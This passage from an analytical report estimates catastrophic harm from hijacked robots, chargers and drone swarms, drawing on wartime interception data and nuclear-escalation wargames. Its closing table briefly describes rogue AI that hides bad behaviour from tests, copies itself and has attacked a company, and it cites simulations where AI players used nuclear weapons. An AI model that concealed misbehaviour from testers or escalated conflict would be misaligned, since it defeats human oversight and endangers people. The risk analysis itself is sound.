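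*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) models attacks on EV charging companies in Germany, using real data on public charging stations and a reconstruction of the national grid. An attacker who took over two charging companies could overload two lines or transformers, one more than the N-1 rule allows. Grid operators would have to respond quickly, but this is much less serious than a national blackout. The attacker in the model also has perfect knowledge of the grid.

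Power generation can also be controlled from central points, and a sudden loss of supply lowers the grid's frequency just as a sudden rise in demand does. According to Euronews (2025), an analysis found that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe, and that losing 3 gigawatts to an attack could seriously affect the grid. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, the underlying report by the consultancy DNV for the industry association SolarPower Europe, recommends allowing remote control of large numbers of small solar systems only from places with security equivalent to the EU's.

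Grid operators can also prepare without securing every device. *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks* presents methods for choosing how much each generator produces, so that a sudden change in demand either overloads no lines or causes overloads that operators can clear quickly. This could make electricity more expensive, because the safest combination of generators is not always the cheapest.

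### What today's robots can physically do

Cars and chargers can do harm with one simple command because they are heavy, fast or powerful. A hijacker who wanted robots to attack people, break equipment or occupy a building would need each machine to do much more.

Battery life limits how long an attack could last. Humanoids typically run for a few hours at most between charges, and a hijacked robot would have to return to a charger that its owner could unplug. This is a good reason to doubt that a robot insurgency could last for weeks, but it offers little protection in the first hour, when most of the robots might have enough charge to operate.

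Strength varies greatly between machines. A small humanoid can lift only light objects, while a factory arm may be strong enough to kill someone but is fixed in place. A robotaxi is less limited than either, since it weighs about two tonnes and moves at traffic speed.

A weak robot can still be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally tried to prevent collisions and excessive force, but a general household robot can also cause harm by creating a hazard, such as leaving a blanket on a heater. The harm may appear long after the action. Limits on a robot's speed and grip would therefore reduce the danger from a hijacked humanoid but not remove it.

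Poor dexterity is probably what most limits the harm hijacked robots could do today. If a robot fails nine in ten everyday tasks, and a plan requires three such tasks in a row, it will complete the plan about once in a thousand attempts (0.1³). A million robots would still succeed about a thousand times if each tried once, but most fleets are far smaller. This calculation may underestimate the risk of crude damage, since knocking something over is easier than folding laundry. It may also overestimate the risk of planned attacks, because people would resist and robots running the same software would tend to fail in the same way.

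Many robots also depend on a cloud service that the company can switch off, or on remote human operators whom a hijacker would have to replace. All robots need maintenance, and owners would be unlikely to repair machines that had attacked them, so the number still working would shrink even if nobody fought back.

### A calculation for three fleets

A rough formula shows how these limits combine:

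expected harm = number of machines × share reachable through one control point × share still acting before shutdown × harm per machine

Here "expected" means the average harm if an attack has begun. "Still acting" means a machine stays under the hijacker's command long enough to do its harm. The table measures harm in deaths and serious injuries. All the values are hypothetical and serve only to compare the factors.

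| | Vacuum fleet | Robotaxi fleet | Future humanoid fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of machines | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share reachable | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Share still acting | 90% | 25% | 20% |
| Harm per machine | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected harm | about 6 | 450 | 3,000 |

Humanoids do more expected harm than vacuums because each machine does far more harm. The two fleets are the same size, and the hijacker keeps control of about ten times as many vacuums, but each humanoid does 5,000 times as much harm as a vacuum. Even if the hijacker could reach every vacuum and nobody shut any down, the vacuum fleet's expected harm would rise only to 10. The robotaxi fleet is fifty times smaller than the vacuum fleet but does about seventy times as much harm. News reports that give only the number of hacked robots therefore omit the most important figure, which is how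 much harm each robot can do.

For robotaxis, the total harm depends most on how quickly the company shuts down the fleet. The harm one car can do is fairly well understood, and a company that runs all its cars through one service can probably reach nearly all of them, but the share that would do harm before being stopped is much less certain. The total would fall from 450 to 18 if the company stopped the fleet so quickly that only 1% of the cars did any harm, and would rise to 1,800 if it failed to stop any of them.

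For humanoids, the main uncertainty is how capable future machines will be. If they remained as clumsy as today's and each machine still acting killed or seriously injured an average of only 0.0005 people, the total would be 30. If half of the machines still acting killed or seriously injured someone, the total would be 30,000. That difference in ability changes the result more than any safety measure in the table.

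Attackers could also reach a larger share of robots without any new flaw in a maker's own servers. Sinha and colleagues note that developers often build robot software on large AI models trained by others, and that these models can have hidden weaknesses that the developers cannot easily check for. Robots from several companies could then share a vulnerability even if the companies kept their control services separate.

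The totals do not account for how likely an attack is. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the humanoid fleet's 3,000 deaths and serious injuries would average 30 a year, though all 3,000 would still happen at once.

The formula treats harm as proportional to the number of machines, which is wrong for systems with a threshold. Hijacking half the appliances needed to trigger automatic cuts on the British grid would cause no cuts. In Manhattan, hijacking the cars of one maker with a 10% share would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the street network. If the cars were instead split evenly among twenty separate communication networks, hijacking one of those would have a less than 10% chance, so halving the number of cars within reach would cut the risk by more than three-quarters.

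Kuroptev and colleagues propose the same remedy for German charging stations. Companies would divide their stations among separate control systems, so that an intruder in one could not reach the rest. Dividing each company's capacity evenly required only 23% more segments than an optimised plan, so a regulator could write a fairly simple rule. The segments would need different passwords and no flaw common to all of them, because an attacker could use such a flaw to take over every station. Independent hardware and software for each segment would provide that separation, but would cost much more.

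## Do defences keep up with attacks by many drones?

Russia, Ukraine and Iran have each launched thousands of attack drones. Their wars are the best evidence on how many drones a defender can stop, although no army has yet faced a hijacked fleet. Most of the figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate their success, so a pattern that appears in several counts is more reliable than any single number.

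The main long-range weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes when it reaches its target. Russia builds its own versions and mixes them with cheap decoy drones that distract the defenders.

### Over Ukraine

OBOZ.UA's *Россия пытается продавить Киев катализацией террора* (2026) gives monthly totals for Russian attack drones and decoys.

| Month in 2026 | Launched | Intercepted | Not intercepted |
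| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 8,150 | 7,642 | 508 (6%) |
| June | 5,749 | 5,289 | 460 (8%) |
| July | 4,515 | 4,073 | 442 (10%) |
| August | 5,004 | 4,307 | 697 (14%) |
| September | 6,438 | 5,575 | 863 (13%) |
| October | 6,076 | 5,294 | 782 (13%) |
| November | 5,990 | 5,182 | 808 (13%) |

Ukraine stopped 89% of almost 42,000 drones over these seven months. Russia launched about a quarter fewer drones in November than in May, but 59% more got past the defences.

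Faster drones are probably the main reason. In October, defenders stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered ones, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). In the last full week of November, they stopped 77% of jet-powered drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. That figure covers only one week, but OBOZ.UA also found that interceptions of jet-powered drones were rising.

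The General Staff reported that defenders destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds in October, or 75%. Its count of Shaheds is higher than OBOZ.UA's total for attack drones and decoys combined, so the number that got through that month could be anywhere from about 800 to 1,600.

A drone that escapes interception may still crash or miss. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) estimates that 15 to 20% of Shaheds hit their targets. Ukraine intercepted about 64% of them in the first ten months of 2025, according to other CSIS data in Censor.NET's *In 10 months, Russia launched more than 44,000 "Shaheds"* (2025). These figures suggest that up to a fifth of the drones escaped interception but did not hit their targets.

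Ukraine seems to launch even more drones at Russia. The Russian defence ministry claims to have shot down 15,800 in November and more than 122,000 since the start of the year (Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026)). Russia does not disclose how many got through. Thomas Withington of the defence institute RUSI says that, as a rule of thumb, 10% do (AP's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026)). If 10% got through on the night Russia claims to have shot down 1,336, about 150 drones reached their targets.

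### Over the Gulf

Iran attacked the Gulf states after American and Israeli air strikes began in late February 2026. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, and 190 to 392 strikes a day over the next week. By June the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026).

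The United Arab Emirates was the main target. By 5 March it had detected 1,072 drones and intercepted 1,001, or 93% (Rasheed, *UAE air defences destroy 6 ballistic missiles and 125 Iranian drones*). Qatar had stopped 98 of 101 ballistic missiles by 3 March but only 24 of 39 drones, or 62%, according to official figures collected by Reuters (2026). The sample is small, but the result fits Withington's warning that air defences designed for aircraft and missiles can struggle with drones.

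Crowded skies also cause accidents. CSIS reports that Kuwait's air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemy aircraft and shot them down.

### Civilian deaths per drone

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) attributes 177 of October's 372 verified civilian deaths to long-range missiles and drones, 92 to glide bombs dropped by aircraft, and 68 to short-range drones. Because it counts missiles and long-range drones together, dividing those 177 deaths by the number of drones launched overstates how many people each drone kills.

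The table combines the launch totals above with UN figures for three months. The June figures come from the Kyiv Independent's *June deadliest month for civilians in Ukraine since April 2022, UN says* (2026), and the September figures come from EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Deaths from long-range missiles and drones | Drones launched | Deaths per 100 drones |
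| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 126 | 5,749 | 2.2 |
| September | 165 | 6,438 | 2.6 |
| October | 177 | 6,076 | 2.9 |

The Future of Life Institute's $400 calculation assumes that 50 of every 100 drones kill someone, which is about 17 times October's rate, the highest in the table. At October's rate, killing 100,000 people would take about 3.4 million drones instead of 200,000.

Missiles could account for a large share of these deaths. Russia fired 429 missiles in July, twice as many as in June, according to Fakti.bg's *July sees highest number of deaths and injuries in Ukraine*, and ballistic missiles are much harder to stop than drones. But the launch totals also include decoys. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, classed only 60% of December's drones as strike drones. If the same was true in October 2026, the rate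 would rise to 4.9 deaths per 100 strike drones, still a tenth of the Institute's figure. The UN's totals are probably too low because it counts only deaths it can verify, but the true number would have to be about ten times higher to match the Institute's figure.

The rate in the Emirates was lower still. By 4 May the country had engaged 2,260 drones and 578 missiles, and 13 people had died (Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026)). Even if drones caused every death, that is about 0.6 deaths per 100 drones engaged.

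### Why the comparison is imperfect

Most of these drones were not launched to kill as many people as possible. Russia uses its long-range weapons to disrupt logistics, damage infrastructure and put pressure on civilians, according to CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion*. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, found that Iran and its allies hit energy sites most often in the Gulf, followed by airports and ports. A drone that sets fire to an oil tank at night may achieve its owner's aim without killing anyone.

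The people under attack were also prepared. Ukrainians have had years to learn what an air-raid alert means and where to shelter. Ukraine has radar, jammers, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones, and the Gulf states have some of the most expensive air defences in the world. A city at peace would be far less prepared, so more drones would get through and more people would be outdoors when they arrived.

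Other differences point the opposite way. A Shahed is large enough to kill several people in a building, whereas the Institute imagines small drones that kill one person each. ISW, a research group that tracks the war, also reports that Russian operators use cameras and radio control to chase moving targets with some Shaheds. A small autonomous drone would have to find its victims without an operator's help.

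Short-range drones match the Institute's scenario more closely because their pilots can hunt individuals. In July they killed 111 civilians near the front, more than in any earlier month of the war, and people in Kherson call these attacks a "safari" (The Straits Times' *Civilian deaths in Ukraine jumped in July as Russia hit cities*). There is no matching count of how many short-range drones Russia launched at civilians, so we can't calculate their success rate.

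Based on the wartime figures, a 50% success rate therefore looks very optimistic for an attacker facing prepared defences. It could still be possible in a surprise attack on an unprepared city, though nobody has demonstrated a rate close to that there either.

### Two popular figures

Choussat, who expects small autonomous drones to become weapons of mass destruction, says that drone strikes cause 80% of casualties in the war. This is best treated as an unverified claim about soldiers, since both armies keep detailed casualty records secret. The share was lower among civilians in October, when short-range drones, long-range drones and long-range missiles together caused 74% of deaths and injuries.

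His statement that 75% of some types of drones never reach their targets is also unverified, and it is hard to test because he does not name the types. It is plausible, though, because if 15 to 20% of Shaheds hit their targets in 2025, 80 to 85% failed, which is a higher failure rate than he gives. Armies can accept such rates when drones are cheap. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as more than 130 small attack drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, an army would get 13 hits for the price of that missile.

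### Jamming and autonomy

Defenders can jam the link a human pilot needs to control a drone and the satellite signals many drones need to navigate. Jamming is attractive because one transmitter can affect many drones and needs no ammunition.

Attackers have responded to jamming in two ways. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without any radio signal. Others carry software that lets them continue after they lose contact. Choussat puts the price of a module that guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight at about $500, roughly the price of a small attack drone. If a drone made every decision on board, the defender would have no command link to jam.

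A fully autonomous drone has to power its own computing. Davis estimates that a small drone carrying a top-end AI chip and a spare battery could run the chip for only about ten seconds. Most drones therefore leave the heavy analysis to a computer on the ground, and jamming can still cut that connection. Simple tasks need much less computing, so jamming will probably lose its value against crude attacks before it does against sophisticated ones.

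### Cheap interceptors and costly missiles

If jamming fails, the defender has to destroy the drone or block its path. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses cost $2,000 to $4,000, according to CSIS. Ukrainian officials claim that these interceptors succeed more than 60% of the time. At a 60% success rate, Ukraine would spend an average of about $3,300 to $6,700 for each drone it brought down. A Shahed costs at least $10,000, so the defender can now spend less than the attacker.

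This advantage disappears against small drones. Spending $3,300 to destroy a $500 drone may make sense if the drone is about to kill someone, but a defender could not do it indefinitely against an enemy with equal resources.

Supply matters as much as price. Ukraine produced more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and deliveries approached 950 a day that December, over five for every drone Russia launched that month. The interceptors still have to be in the right place, with trained crews and sensors that can find the target. After three days of war in the Gulf, Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute asked how long the defenders could sustain their success. Every costly missile they fire at a drone also leaves one fewer to stop ballistic missiles. Drones can also help missiles get through by complicating what defenders see on their screens, as British Defence Intelligence (2026)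 noted.

### When numbers overwhelm a defence

Davis draws on equations by the naval researcher Wayne Hughes, who showed that a weaker fleet could destroy a stronger one if its first salvo of missiles exceeded what the other side could shoot down. A simplified version explains why simultaneous attacks are so dangerous:

drones that get through = N − p × min(N, C)

N is the number of drones, C is the number the defenders can engage before the attack ends, and p is their chance of stopping each drone they engage. The table uses illustrative values of 500 for C and 90% for p.

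| Drones arriving together | Drones that get through | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 1,550 | 78% |

Defences can engage only a limited number of drones in one attack. Up to that limit, sending twice as many drones gets twice as many through, and every drone beyond it gets through. A city with no defences has a limit of zero, so all the drones get through.

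The wartime totals show no clear sign that attackers have reached such a limit. Ukraine intercepted the largest share of drones in May, when Russia launched the most. By the end of 1 March, Iran had fired 541 drones at the Emirates, which stopped 506, or 94% (Middle East Eye). But monthly totals can hide a few nights when many drones got through, and an attacker who concentrated a month's drones on one city would strain its defences much more.

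### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked long-range bombers at Russian air bases far from the front, using 117 drones it had secretly moved close to the bases. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) compares about $35,000 worth of drones, at an estimated $300 each, with $7 billion worth of Russian aircraft, which would be a ratio of 200,000 to one. The $7 billion figure has not been independently verified, and the $35,000 leaves out the agents, transport and eighteen months of preparation. Even so, the raid destroyed aircraft worth far more than the whole operation is likely to have cost.

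The attack succeeded with few drones because it was a surprise. Russia brings down most of the hundreds of Ukrainian drones it faces on an ordinary night, but its air bases were not ready for an attack from nearby. Schneier quotes a commentator who asks what would stop China from doing the same to American bases. The question also applies to cities, since civilian targets are usually easier to approach than military ones.

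The raid is weaker evidence about mass killing. Parked bombers are large, valuable and stationary, and 117 hits on them could change a war. The same number of hits on people would be terrible but would cause far fewer than 100,000 deaths. An attacker who wanted that many deaths would have to hide hundreds of thousands of drones, and each extra shipment or helper would increase the chance of discovery. It is also harder to surprise a defender a second time. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that fairly simple armoured hangars would protect parked aircraft.

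### Has anyone used a real swarm?

Most reports of drone swarms describe drones that merely attack at the same time. Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that Russia's mass attacks are not swarms because the drones do not coordinate with one another.

*Countering Swarms* (Bell, 2022) cites a stricter definition of a swarm from the US National Academies: at least 40 small drones that communicate, act as a unit and position themselves relative to one another. Bell wrote that nobody had yet used a true swarm of small drones against an enemy.

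Ukraine has since used small groups of coordinating drones that meet the basic definition of a swarm, but no known battlefield use meets the National Academies' standard. Operation Spiderweb used more than enough drones for that standard, but nothing suggests that they coordinated with one another. The largest attacks so far have therefore relied on numbers and planning, and the wars provide little evidence about how well defences would cope with a large swarm.

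### Attack and defence in cities

Choussat thinks the attacker will win in cities. Small drones are hard to distinguish from birds and clutter on radar, and buildings hide them from interceptors. Nets protect only the places they cover. Walls block much of the effect of weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Shooting at drones over crowded streets may hurt the people below. Defenders must install most of these protections in advance, which gives the attacker time to study them.

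Peacetime laws can also hinder defence against drones. In 2022, American local police and private companies risked breaking federal law if they disabled a drone, even one that seemed dangerous (Bell 2022). Governments can change such laws quickly, but equipping and training thousands of police forces takes longer.

Ukraine built a large interceptor drone industry while under attack, and its forces have kept finding new uses for the interceptors. ISW (2026) reported the first interception of a Shahed by a drone launched from an uncrewed boat. Russian developers are also adapting, and have begun adding radio detectors to help their drones evade interceptors. Davis compares this contest to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can just to stay in place.

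The race between drones and defences does not help a city that has not begun to build defences. Choussat's case is therefore strongest for the first hours of a surprise attack and weaker for a campaign that lasts months. But the attacker would also have a problem in those first hours, because the weapon would never have been tested at full scale against people who run, hide and shut their doors.

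Better data could narrow the disagreement. The UN could count deaths from drones and missiles separately, and the armies could publish the number of launches and interceptions for each night and city. Choussat's view would gain support if the share of drones getting through rose sharply in the largest attacks, but the case for defence would be much stronger if that share stayed near 10% even when a thousand drones approached one city.

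The most useful missing figures are how many small autonomous drones find a person in a built-up area without a pilot's help, how many of them a city's defences can stop, and what each interception costs. Governments could measure the last two in exercises with unarmed drones, including some that give the city no time to prepare.

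## Would harm on this scale threaten the global order?

An attack with machines could kill a great many people without breaking the global order, so the last premise needs its own evidence. Most published thresholds for a global catastrophe count deaths or money rather than disorder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses would count as a global catastrophe, even if part of the world escaped unharmed, while 10,000 deaths might not. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets a lower threshold of one million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period ranging from minutes to several years.

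The 3,000 deaths and serious injuries caused by the hypothetical humanoid fleet fall far short of either threshold, as do 100,000 deaths from a drone attack on one city. Killing a million people would take two million drones on the Future of Life Institute's assumptions, but about 34 million at the rate of deaths per drone in Ukraine in October 2026.

### Deaths and disorder

The table gives round figures for four past shocks. Estimates of the three larger tolls vary widely.

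| Shock | Deaths | Effect on the global order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | It held, though the United States went to war in Afghanistan and later in Iraq |
| Covid-19, 2020 and 2021 | About 15 million | It held, despite closed borders and a deep recession |
| First World War | 15 to 20 million | It broke, and four empires collapsed |
| Second World War | More than 60 million | It broke, and the victors built a new one |

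Covid-19 killed almost as many people in two years as the First World War did in four, but no major state collapsed. This comparison slightly overstates how resilient the modern order is, because the world's population was much smaller during the war, which killed about five times as large a share of it. The 1918 influenza pandemic is a fairer comparison. It probably killed more people than the war, yet the war did far more to redraw borders and bring down governments.

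Whether an attack disrupts the global order seems to depend more on what governments then do to one another than on how many people it kills. The First World War began after an assassin killed two people in Sarajevo. The Future of Life Institute puts the economic cost of the September 11 attacks in the trillions of dollars, and much of any such total comes from the response to the attacks.

A limited attack could become a global one if it drew nuclear states into war, if a government retaliated against the wrong enemy, or if economies lost machines they depended on. This list leaves aside a seizure of power within one state.

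### Swarms and nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues think drone swarms are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future, partly because a 2019 forecast said buyers worldwide would purchase only about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. The forecast probably covered only larger models, but it is no longer a good reason to think drones will be scarce, since Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year.

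Their other reasons remain more convincing. A terrorist group could hardly prepare an attack on that scale in secret, and most states that could afford one already have more destructive weapons. Drones may not be cheaper than nuclear weapons, either. Estimates for a North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million, so one that killed 200,000 people would cost less per death than the Institute's drones, excluding the costs of the missile and of developing the bomb.

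Maas and colleagues consider the links between AI and nuclear weapons a much greater risk. Nuclear arsenals can already kill hundreds of millions of people, so AI could raise the risk of catastrophe just by making their use more likely. An American war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. Some climate scientists predict that 100 bombs dropped on cities would reduce harvests enough to put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though other researchers dispute these models.

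AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in several ways. A government could let software authorise a launch, although few seem interested in doing so. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide, help hackers attack nuclear command systems, or fill a crisis with false information. None of these dangers requires large numbers of machines. Mass deployment would matter more if cheap naval drones were used to track an enemy's nuclear-armed submarines, because a state that feared losing its submarines might strike first.

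*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. On this view, a fleet of submarine-hunting drones could be very dangerous even if it killed no one. A hijacked fleet of taxis would not threaten any country's ability to retaliate, so the affected country's government would have time to investigate.

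In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation's annual survey of threats to humanity, Garcia (2026) also gives most weight to nuclear command, calling the use of AI there the gravest risk from military AI. She fears that leaders in a crisis might feel forced to authorise a response before they understood what was happening, and that ungoverned military AI could undermine the institutions that have helped prevent war between great powers for eight decades. Her chapter supports the view that military AI could threaten the global order, but it offers little evidence on whether mass-deployed machines would, because it does not discuss drone swarms or hijacked robots.

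### What a small rise in nuclear risk would cost

The Future of Life Institute tries to estimate how much harm autonomous weapons could do by making nuclear war more likely. Its calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected extra deaths = deaths in a nuclear war × existing chance of that war × relative rise in the chance

The Institute assumes that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year, that the chance of one over the next few decades is about 0.5 to 20%, and that autonomous weapons raise this chance by a tenth (from 5% to 5.5%, for example). The added risk amounts to about 500,000 to 150 million expected deaths. This is an average over possible futures, most of which have no nuclear war.

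| Deaths in the war | Existing chance | Relative rise | Expected extra deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 10% | 500,000 |
| 7 billion | 0.5% | 10% | 3.5 million |
| 1 billion | 20% | 10% | 20 million |
| 7 billion | 20% | 10% | 140 million, which the Institute rounds to 150 million |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 1% | 50,000 |
| 7 billion | 20% | 1% | 14 million |

The existing chance of war accounts for most of the range, because its highest value is 40 times its lowest, while the death toll varies only sevenfold. Even the lower toll may be too high. The 285 million deaths in the 1962 plan are well under a billion, so the Institute's figure probably includes deaths from famine after the war. The Institute also gives an expected economic loss of $0.1 trillion to $10 trillion, but its own inputs give $0.5 trillion to $20 trillion for a war that destroys $1 quadrillion.

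The argument depends most on the 10% rise, which the Institute assumes rather than derives. A commenter on the post thought it too pessimistic. He pointed out that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so preventing a quarter of those deaths through automation would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. That is more than the Institute's lowest estimate of the harm. He also argued that incidents would be less likely to escalate if fewer people died in them.

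With the Institute's lowest inputs, autonomous weapons would have to raise the risk of nuclear war by 13% to cancel out the lives saved. But if a nuclear war would kill two billion people and its existing chance were 5%, a rise of less than 1% would be enough. So unless the true values are close to the Institute's lowest, whether autonomous weapons raise the risk at all matters more than whether they raise it by as much as 10%.

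### Escalation at machine speed

The Institute expects a rise mainly because autonomous weapons would have to fight one another. Commanders want to know what their weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict a weapon can defeat it. Both sides therefore have reason to build machines that behave unpredictably and react faster than people can intervene. If two such forces met during a crisis, both governments might be unable to stop the fighting in time.

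RAND explored this danger in a wargame reported in 2020. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step it considers minor but the other does not. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve. The researchers warned that machines would probably be poor at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

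RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with lead researcher Yuna Wong, describes a game in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much. Instead the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". This supports the commenter's view that human deaths drive escalation, but it also suggests that starting a conflict with machines may not prevent those deaths.

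The game is useful evidence that such escalation could happen, but not a basis for estimating how often it would. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* quotes RAND's finding and adds that a UN disarmament institute and an American commission on AI share the concern. Their agreement gives the concern some authority, but it is not equivalent to three separate experiments.

League and Dawson, researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that most wargames have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables to support firm conclusions. Human players are also strongly biased towards action, perhaps because doing nothing makes the game dull.

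In an earlier study, Kenneth Payne found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. League and Dawson ran their own game, in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. These players avoided war, even after one country received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their result can't establish why the AI players escalated, but it suggests that an army should worry about the goals it gives its AI as well as the AI's speed.

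### Retaliation against the wrong country

A government that cannot tell who attacked it may still feel it has to respond. In the RAND exercise on a robot attack in Los Angeles, whether the players chose to confront China or ask for its help depended on whom they blamed. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks made the players favour more aggressive responses.

Hijacked machines would make this problem worse. A robot might be made in a Chinese factory, belong to an American company and take orders from someone in a third country. Many Americans would suspect China first, especially after years of official warnings about Chinese machines. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for cases where a third party interferes with nuclear command systems and causes two states to fight a nuclear war. Someone could try to start such a war deliberately, but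 a hijacker who wanted only money or attention might also cause a crisis by accident.

Governments have gone to war on mistaken beliefs. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Leaders would probably demand much better evidence before attacking China or Russia, and a country that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack loses little by waiting for that evidence.

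The record of cyberattacks is also somewhat reassuring. Sulmeyer observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this. But an attack that killed people in the streets would be harder to ignore than most of those operations.

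The players in the RAND exercise identified steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might control and stopping dangerous robots. These steps would reduce the harm while investigators worked and give leaders an alternative to retaliation, which could matter a great deal if the public was demanding action.

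### When an economy loses its machines

An attack could also do lasting damage by making people afraid to use machines they need. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American airlines took almost three years to regain their passenger numbers, partly because the economy was weak. Air passengers could drive or stay at home, but a city that had replaced most of its drivers and warehouse staff with machines would have fewer alternatives.

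The response could do more economic damage than the attack. Players in the RAND exercise expected their emergency measures to have serious economic side effects, but did not know how large these would be. A government that switched off every robot of one type might stop factories and deliveries that the attacker had not disrupted. If it then banned all machines from the suspected country, buyers might struggle to replace them.

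Losses of this kind could reach Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold with very few deaths. The world economy now produces more than $110 trillion a year, so losing 3% of output for three years would be enough. But Covid-19 probably cost more than $10 trillion, and the global order survived. Economic damage therefore seems unlikely to break it unless countries also stop trading with one another or fight over what remains.

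Maas and colleagues consider attacks on chokepoints in global supply networks, such as shipping canals, which could cause shortages far away. They doubt that such attacks would need autonomous weapons and are unsure whether the effects would reach their threshold of a million deaths. Shortages also develop more slowly than a missile exchange, so governments have time to ration supplies and find substitutes.

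### How likely is it?

The main advocates and critics of the argument do not estimate the probability that mass-deployed machines will be used to break the global order. Turchin gives 1% for human extinction by drone swarms, Davidson gives 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and the Institute gives 0.5 to 20% for nuclear war between major powers from any cause. These figures are for different events, so they cannot be used as estimates of that probability.

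An estimate would need the yearly chance of a machine attack that kills thousands of people and the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear war. If these were, for example, 1% and 2%, the chance of nuclear war by this route would be 0.02% a year, or about 0.6% over thirty years. That would more than double the Institute's lowest estimate of the existing risk but add only about 3% to the highest in relative terms.

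Both inputs are invented, and the chance of escalation is especially hard to estimate. The attacks of 2001 did not lead to war between nuclear states, but one case is too little evidence to tell a 2% chance from a 20% chance. Forecasters might be able to narrow the range. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2024) introduced a pilot study of whether forecasting helps to assess such dangers, using imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and China, North Korea or Russia. A similar study could ask forecasters about an attack by hijacked machines twice, once with a known attacker and once with an unknown one. The difference between their answers would indicate how much not knowing the attacker adds to the risk.

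## Comparison with accidents, engineered pathogens and rogue AI

Governments already worry about other ways technology could cause large-scale harm, and several overlap with an attack by machines. The table compares four dangers. Fleet misuse covers hijacked robots, purpose-built drones and machine forces loyal to a few people. A rogue AI is one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

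| Question | Fleet misuse | Fleet accidents | Engineered pathogens | Rogue AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must anyone intend the harm? | Yes | No | No, a pathogen could escape from a laboratory | No person has to |
| How many people are needed? | One intruder, or thousands of factory workers | None | Possibly a small skilled group | None for the attack itself |
| Does the danger multiply itself? | Rarely | No, but one fault can reach every copy | Yes | Software can copy itself, but robots can't |
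| What warning is there? | Minutes after a break-in, months or years for a secret factory | Usually none | Days or weeks, while the first cases spread | Bad behaviour in tests, unless the AI hides it |
| Can it be switched off? | Often, if the owner still has the control point | The machines have usually stopped already | No | Yes, if people still control its computers |
| What has been observed? | Small hijacks and large wartime drone attacks | Millions of computers and hundreds of robotaxis stopping | Natural pandemics, but no known engineered one | Agents attacking a company, but no takeover |

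### When machines fail together

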